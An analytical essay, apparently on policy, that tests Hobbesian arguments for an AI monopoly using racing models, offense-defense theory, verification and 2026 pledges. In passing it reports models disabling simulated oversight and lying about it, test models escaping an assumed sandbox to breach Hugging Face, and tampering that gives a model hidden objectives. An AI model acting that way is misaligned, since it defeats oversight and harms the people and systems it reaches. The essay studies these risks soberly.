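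The finding about information raises a problem for treaties, because inspectors who reassure each side may also reveal how close the race is. But the model concerns knowledge of capabilities. Inspectors who checked precautions would give the teams a different kind of knowledge, which might let them agree to leave the equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety. This is probably the clearest formal support for an AI monopoly. However, the model assumes that complete precautions remove all risk, and it leaves out how the teams come to merge and how the winner treats everyone else.

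### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026) argues that developers would not slow down even if they thought a disaster would be very bad. In the model, two equal players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize, V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players lose D. The first mover therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

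For example, let I be 1, π be 0.8, D be 20 and V be 5. The first mover expects to lose 1 and the second expects to lose 4, so each would rather go first despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 1.25 to 6.25. A larger catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment. If D rises to 100, players still deploy at 1.25, but deployment isn't worth its risk until the prize reaches 26.25.

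Tan also considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. This player gains an extra D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>) by going first, so the more it fears disaster, the more it wants to win. Hobbes did not describe this form of diffidence, in which a developer races because it doubts its rival's competence.

The result depends on what happens to a player who waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway, with the same risk of disaster. If both could wait and get nothing, waiting would be better than an expected loss of 1, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, where holding back can mean survival, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. He suggests that developers should share the prize, or that they should forfeit a large deposit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Someone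 would have to enforce either remedy, but this wouldn't require a monopolist.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by changing the assumed effect of waiting. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. The paper measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, against a safe win worth 1.

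For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays only a small part, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that is behind has more to gain from racing. In one case with a moderate gap, the state behind would join a pause only if C were at least 3.6, while the leader would pause at any value of C as long as its rival did too.

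This moratorium is closer to slow and safe development than to a ban, since someone still wins the prize. A pause would be less attractive if it meant giving up superintelligence or left some risk in place. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, but the American policy that Ferguson describes suggests otherwise.

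The two models partly concern different stages. Tan's players already have a system to deploy, while the states in the other model are still deciding whether to develop one. Tan expects inspections to calm a race early on but provoke a sprint once someone gets close to winning. Together, the two models suggest that an agreement has the best chance well before then.

### A simulated Leviathan

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Hobbes's account would play out among AI agents. They gave some land and a little food to nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or make a gift. A robbed agent could fight back or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection.

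In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one sovereign, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a sovereign to 4% afterwards, trade rose from 13% to 23%, and no agent ever made a gift.

Much of this outcome came from the instructions. Dai and colleagues told the agents to be self-centred and suspicious, to rob when they ran short of food and to value glory. A subordinate could not rebel or choose a new master, and it changed masters only when its own master submitted to another agent. Because submission was permanent, power could concentrate but hardly ever disperse. Unlike the agents, real developers can break alliances, appeal to courts or restart their programs. The agents also had no technology that could destroy them all.

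One result counts against Hobbes. When the researchers restricted agents to their most likely responses, a proxy for rationality, the agents robbed and fought more and formed a sovereign later or not at all. The choice of model probably matters too. In prisoner's dilemmas set by Cobben and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for both sides 98% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A simulation built on one old model can show that a set of rules can produce a sovereign, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic or the Chinese government would do.

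### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. In 2023 the company pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind the capabilities of its models. It replaced that pledge in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

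This is close to Hobbes's warning about performing first. It also resembles the position of the leading state in Roussel and colleagues' model, which can pause because its rival is unlikely to overtake it. A company that only wanted to win would have no reason to consider stopping while ahead, so the new condition suggests that Anthropic sees itself in something like a stag hunt.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The condition doesn't require anything of Anthropic until it has such a lead, and a company could have written the same words out of fear of losing customers rather than fear of a reckless rival. Strong competitors were also not new in 2026, since OpenAI was already ahead when Anthropic made the original pledge. A better test would be whether Anthropic paused once its rivals had verifiably done so. An American law that imposed the same pause on every domestic developer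 could provide that test and remove the fear of being overtaken by OpenAI or Google, but it would not bind a competitor in China.

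## Offense dominance, the premise that is often left unstated

A race among AI developers justifies a sovereign only if it could lead to harm that nobody else can prevent or contain. That claim is Premise 2, and most people who want to concentrate control over AI assert it with little argument. If people could easily protect themselves against one another's AI, they would have much less reason to give one holder control of all of it.

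### When defense is cheap

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces the theory behind offense dominance, in which attacking costs less than defending, to the political scientist Robert Jervis. In 1978, Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. Relative cost mainly affects arms races, while an advantage in striking first can turn a crisis into a war.

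Suppose 50 cents of defense cancels out a dollar of attack. A state whose rival buys $100 million of new weapons can restore its safety for $50 million. Even if this alarms the rival, it will spend less still in response, so the arms race dies down. But if it takes two dollars of defense to cancel out a dollar of attack, both states will buy offensive weapons instead and have a reason to use them early.

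Jervis concluded that if defense has a large enough advantage, states of similar size can largely escape the state of nature without any common power. Hobbes's farmer would not need to subdue his neighbours if he could build a wall they could not breach. Likewise, a government with cheap protection against AI-run hacking and engineered viruses could tolerate rival developers.

A stronger offense does not always make anarchy worse, however. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. That last result makes sense for the conquest of territory,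 but probably not for an engineered pandemic.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom states premise 2 more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball.

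Bostrom supposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

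He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Imagined case | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction | Extremely effective policing within states |
| 2a | Whoever starts a nuclear war survives it | Powerful states have incentives to do enormous harm | Effective global governance |
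| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Many people each gain by doing slight harm | Global agreement, enforced within each state |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the danger | More caution before the experiment |

The teenager in Noah Smith's example, who uses an AI agent to design a virus, would be a Type 1 danger. A race between governments for decisive AI is closer to Type 2a. Bostrom illustrates the policing that Type 1 might require by imagining everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, tagging everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Persuasion would achieve much less. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because with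 some technologies very few such people would be enough to cause it.

These remedies concentrate the power to watch and punish, which makes them closer to an enforced ban than to an AI monopoly. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, such as the risk of tyranny. The hypothesis is about what would follow from a black ball, so someone who relies on premise 2 still has to show that AI is one.

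### Ten developers and one

Simple arithmetic makes a monopoly look much safer. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single developer of the same kind. Over ten years, the risk would be about 87% with ten developers and 18% with one.

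The comparison changes when its assumptions do:

| Assumption | Yearly risk with ten developers | Yearly risk with one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 18% | 2% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 10% | 2% |
| Nine careful developers at 0.5% and a careless one at 15.5% | 19% | 0.5% or 15.5%, depending on who is left |
| Each other developer has a 25% chance of containing a catastrophe | 1.5% | 2% |

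Developers might share a flaw because they train their models in similar ways. Removing nine of the developers would then do little to reduce the risk from that flaw.

Differences in care between developers matter more. By stopping only the careless developer, a regulator could reduce the total risk from 19% to about 4% and leave nine competitors in business. A monopoly would reduce the risk further if a careful developer held it, but would be much worse if the careless one did. The careless one might win, since cutting safety helps a team to win in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, although a winner without rivals would have no reason to keep cutting it.

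In the last row, the other developers help to contain a disaster, perhaps by finding a security hole or by running defensive systems of their own. If each of the nine others has an independent one-in-four chance of succeeding, ten developers are safer than one. They would help little if the attack took far fewer resources than any defense, or if all nine relied on the same defense and it failed. The case for a monopoly therefore depends heavily on how well defense works.

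The calculation also assumes that risk depends on the number of developers. If it depends on the amount of work instead, a monopolist running ten large projects might face the original 18% risk.

### Attack and accident

Offense dominance is relevant only to the half of premise 2 about deliberate attacks. It does not explain why a developer would lose control of its own system, although good defenses elsewhere might limit the damage.

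In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system would need the capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. They note that in laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In February 2026, however, they judged that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

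A common power would prevent some accidents better than others. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance and needed ten more years to settle the matter. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Because rivalry would cause that accident, he classes it as Type 2a, and a common power could help by removing the rival. But in a Type 0 accident, everyone wrongly believes the technology is worth the risk, so a common power would make the same mistake.

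In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI was testing some of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

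Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They blame OpenAI for disabling safeguards without isolating the models properly. If they are right, better containment would have prevented the breach, but having fewer developers would not have. OpenAI would also be an obvious candidate to run an AI monopoly, so a monopolist might well make the same mistake.

### How investment changes the balance

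Cheap AI lets attackers and defenders do much more of what they already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, further investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

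A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share x of them. The attacker can break in through any flaw that it finds and the defender does not fix. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the chance that a given flaw is usable is x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half. The last column below assumes that the defender fixes in time only 80% of the flaws it finds.

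| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance of a break-in if the defender fixes all it finds | Chance if it fixes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

More searching mostly gives the attacker new ways in when both sides find few flaws, but by the time both find nearly all of them, the defender has fixed almost all of them. If repairs are slow, though, the defender loses most of the benefit of better searching.

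*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about money, noting that the result by Garfinkel and Dafoe matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. Some leading firms do, but many other organizations lag. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that even defenders who invest can lose ground. In its model, an attacker's AI can both strengthen attacks and undermine the defenses its target has bought. The more protection the target buys, the more it has to lose from this undermining, so its early advantage can shrink as its spending grows.

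### Cyberattacks in 2026

The evidence on hacking does not clearly favor offense or defense. Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defense does. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, but they must get through every layer of protection on a network that the defender designed and can watch. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. Costs are also hard to compare directly, because estimates for an offensive operation vary by a factor of a million.

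Attackers' tools have improved. Woodward and Rogoyski report results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

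By July, the strongest closed models could often get all the way through the simulated corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart used to test Kimi K3. Completing the network's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their safeguards off, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

Real attacks have been less impressive. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's models against about 30 organizations. The model did 80–90% of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and its output included made-up results that the hackers had to check. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems.

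Defenders can use the same skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organizers had planted in real software. They also warn that broad restrictions on AI could slow defensive work. A monopoly would therefore need to share its tools with the hospitals, banks and governments that have to repair their systems, and the tools could leak from any of them.

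For now, AI probably helps attackers most against neglected systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts the Chrome browser, which is updated often, with critical infrastructure, which is updated slowly and where one overlooked flaw may be enough for an attacker. The evidence so far supports spending much more on repairs, but it does not show that hacking alone could bring down a civilization.

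### Biological weapons

Premise 2 is more plausible in biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that cures and other defenses would arrive well after an engineered pathogen, since they take a long time to develop and many existing viruses still have no cure. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers have also used an AI model to design a substantially altered virus, though it infects only bacteria.

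But it is unclear how much this helps someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite one recent trial in which AI without safeguards substantially helped people with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials, with small samples and weaker models, found little or no effect. A would-be attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, which gives defenders several chances to intervene. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

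A monopoly on the largest general models would also not cover many of the relevant systems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Even with a monopoly on general models, controlling these tools would require rules for biology laboratories and DNA suppliers.

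### The defender's head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why dangerous capabilities spread. Better chips and methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build more capable models, so they usually discover a dangerous capability first and can use it to prepare defenses before other developers have it.

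The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is a rough measure of this head start. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network, about as far as the best public models had got in their simulated attack early that year. If the two tests are comparable, this suggests a lag of perhaps four to six months. The gap was wider in a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so 20 times on average.

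A head start of half a year may be enough for a company that updates its software every few weeks, but it is very little time for a water utility or a vaccine developer. A monopoly that restricted chips and banned open-weight releases might lengthen the head start, which is an argument in its favor. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that in fields such as biotechnology, even superior models may not provide a defense.

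People can also try to change the balance. Bostrom calls for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, ideally so that protection arrives first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for a similar approach, which he called defensive acceleration. He presented it partly as a way to avoid concentrating power, since people who can protect themselves need less protection from a central authority. In biology, protective work could include cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and earlier detection of outbreaks.

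This approach would weaken premise 2 wherever it worked, but it has limits. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out that the same AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. They also think offensive uses are often easier to develop, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Bostrom accepts that differential development cannot by itself solve cases where destruction has a permanent advantage. Nuclear missiles may be such a case. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States spent heavily on a shield against them during the Cold War but never made it impermeable.

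### The monopolist as a target

If attack is easier than defense, the monopolist is vulnerable too. Thieves would have one very valuable target, and stealing a copy of the monopolist's model could immediately end the monopoly. Concentrating development would leave fewer places to protect, but it would also give every excluded government a reason to attack the same place.

Many of the people best placed to steal the model would work for the monopolist. Lohn notes that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. Suppose 1,000 employees could each copy the model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of doing so for money, ideology or a foreign government. The chance of at least one leak would be about 63% a year. Limiting access to 50 people would reduce it to about 5%, but would leave fewer people able to check the monopolist's work.

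An insider could also alter the model without removing it. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a system's development so that it behaves differently under certain conditions or pursues a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it. If there were several developers, the others might expose or resist a compromised system, whereas someone who tampered with a monopolist's model would have influence over the only system of its kind.

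## Whether order needs a sovereign

According to premise 3, only a common power will restrain AI developers. Hobbes's own claim about people was slightly weaker. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so pays. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone in the state of nature, and that a known promise-breaker can join a defensive alliance only if its members misjudge him. Reputation can therefore provide some of the restraint that a sovereign would, and game theorists have since worked out when it is enough.

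### When the future restrains a cheat

Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and its rival scores 0. Each will hold back until the other races, and will then race in every later round.

Whether the rule works depends on δ, the weight a developer gives to each round compared with the one before. If δ is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, because the developer is impatient or there may not be a next round.

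1. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
2. Racing now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Holding back is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

The two developers have no sovereign here, and each punishes the other by going back to racing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980, and the winning strategy, tit for tat, copied the rival's last move. It needs a δ of at least two-thirds, but it lets a rival return to good behaviour, which would be useful if inspectors sometimes raised false alarms. However, the result shows only that restraint can last. Two developers that expect each other to race will do so at any value of δ.

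The calculation also assumes that a developer always notices cheating by the next round and can still punish it, but neither assumption is safe for AI. If a rival notices each round of cheating only with probability q, restraint requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). Restraint is even harder to sustain if cheating can produce a victory that makes punishment impossible. Suppose that racing while the rival holds back has a chance w of producing a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined, and that the winner scores 5 in every later round. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − w)).

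| Chance | Weight needed if this is the chance that a round of cheating goes unnoticed | Weight needed if this is the chance that cheating wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | No weight is enough |
| 90% | 0.91 | No weight is enough |

A patient developer can have reason to comply even when inspections are fairly poor. But once cheating has an even chance of winning outright, patience doesn't help, because the average of 5 for winning and 1 for failing is 3, as much as the developer gets by complying. A developer that feared its own system might value victory at much less than 5. If it valued victory below 3, caring enough about the future would again keep it from cheating.

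Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is therefore about the size of w. People who expect rivals to match each advance within months should think w is small. Those who expect a system to speed up its own development until nobody can catch up should think w is much larger, and they have a better argument for a common power.

### States, fishers and clans

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, described in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) how states keep order without a government. He argued that they form a society when they recognize common interests, accept common rules and share institutions such as diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. Bull counted war among these institutions because states use it to enforce rules and to stop any one state from dominating. The order he described therefore allows a good deal of fighting.

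Order among states can survive without a sovereign partly because states are harder to destroy than people. A state under attack usually has time to find allies and fight back, while a person in Hobbes's state of nature can be killed in his sleep. The United States and China are still hard to destroy in this way, and both have embassies, treaties and a strong interest in surviving. A decisive strategic advantage would end this protection, because the other states could no longer combine to stop the strongest. Bull accepted that nuclear weapons had already made states more like Hobbes's vulnerable individuals.

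The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied order on a much smaller scale. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked at communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for long periods without ruining them, and found eight features that the successful ones tended to have:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
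- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets the users organize
- for large systems, several layers of organization

One of her cases is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots by the early 1970s. Their cooperative spent a decade working out a remedy. Each September the fishers drew lots for named spots. Every day until January each boat moved one spot east, and from January to May it moved back west, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Whoever had a good spot that day would be there to claim it and would see any intruder, so the fishers needed no inspectors.

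Frontier developers share some features of the self-governing groups Ostrom studied. They are few, they know one another, and they could probably agree on who belongs to the group. But fishers notice when someone blocks their nets, while rival developers may not learn of a secret training run until the finished system appears. Small penalties for first offences also make sense only if the first offence is survivable.

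Somalia is a harder test, because it had no effective central government for years after the dictator Siad Barre fell in 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 indicators from the last years of Barre's rule with those from 2000–2005 and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to 48.5 years, infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, and extreme poverty fell from 60% to 43% of the population. Adult literacy and school enrolment fell.

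Leeson credits part of this to customary law. If a man kills or robs someone, his clan relatives owe the victim's family compensation, so they have a reason to restrain him. If they refuse to pay, the victim's clan may retaliate. This works when people can identify the offender and his relatives can afford to make amends. Ordinary AI accidents might meet both conditions, with companies and their insurers in place of the clan, but a pandemic would fail the second because no company could compensate for it.

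The figures also have serious limits. Leeson's comparison leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. Aid, money from relatives abroad and mobile phones would probably have improved some indicators under any regime. The statistics are rough, and the northern region of Somaliland built its own government. Most importantly, Barre's government was one of the worst in Africa, so Leeson's evidence suggests that statelessness can be better than a predatory state, but not that it is better than a decent one.

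### What inspectors could detect

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Nuclear agreements have a better record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arms, and test bans. The strongest inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record.

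Older systems did worse. Inspectors who concentrated on the sites governments had declared repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker also points out that weak checks can make cheating more likely, because each side wants to act first.

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect. Suppose one Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum. A run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 chips and about 40 megawatts of power, so satellites and electricity records would probably reveal the site. But a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both MAGIC and the draft by Scher and colleagues, would need only about 290 chips and could fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to catch a run that small. The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s therefore makes sense,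 since 16 chips would take about five years to finish such a run.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing, which counting them does not reveal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and test whether the recorded training would produce the snapshots. Baker thinks checks built into chips could become no harder than the nuclear inspections that states have accepted. This would require affordable methods that protect secrets, and a limited inspection system that governments could strengthen quickly.

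Even good chip inspections would miss stolen models, better training methods, and chips a government hid before the treaty began. Inspectors could confirm that a developer stayed under a compute threshold, but not that its model was safe or that it had kept its other safety promises. Outsiders would need access to the company to check those.

### The promises of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards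 as automation accelerates*.

The letter bound nobody, so there was no compliance to check. It is useful as testimony because employees inside the race described roughly the fear in premise 1 and admitted that the means of coordinating a slowdown did not yet exist. Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter is equally consistent with a stag hunt.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

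Both companies made nearly the same promise, so their conduct can be compared. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly question a redaction. METR cannot access model architecture or customer data. Anthropic's other evaluators had less access, and one still needed permission to publish.

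OpenAI's version, announced on November 16, was narrower. OpenAI admitted four organizations, including METR, and promised them access to some source code, training data and unfinished models. Transluce, one of the four, describes its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program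 because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

Outsiders spotted the shortfall within days, partly because the assessors published their terms. This promise was therefore fairly easy to check, but the only penalty for falling short was criticism. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. And the promise concerned access, so a company could keep it while racing as fast as before.

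The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, covers more companies but has the same weakness. The signatories agreed to set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after very different audits. None of the four measures limits how fast anyone may build. The accord did have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI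 cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its assessors.

The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping matter more for premise 3, because they involved two parties with no authority above them. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. It is easy to check whether the meetings take place, but a government could conceal an incident without clearly breaking the agreement.

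They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no way of checking this. It is hard to imagine one, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's choice. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese firms rent abroad.

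The two leaders were at least meeting often, with another summit due in December, and frequent meetings give each side more to lose by cheating. But much seemed to depend on their personal relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump had only two years left in office, so an agreement that relied on that relationship might not last.

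### The Hobbesian reply

A follower of Hobbes could accept all of this and still defend premise 3. The fishers of Alanya gave the mayor and local police a copy of their list every year, and Turkish law recognized their cooperative's authority. Most of Ostrom's communities lived under states that kept armed strangers from seizing the whole fishery or pasture. Somali clans had no state above them, but they paid compensation partly because they feared revenge. Neither a state nor fear of revenge enforced the 2026 pledges, and OpenAI's retreat from Altman's promise is much what Hobbes would have expected without such enforcement.

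This reply is right about voluntary pledges, and Amodei now seems to agree. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development. But American companies already answer to governments that could enforce such a law. California sued OpenAI the same month, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

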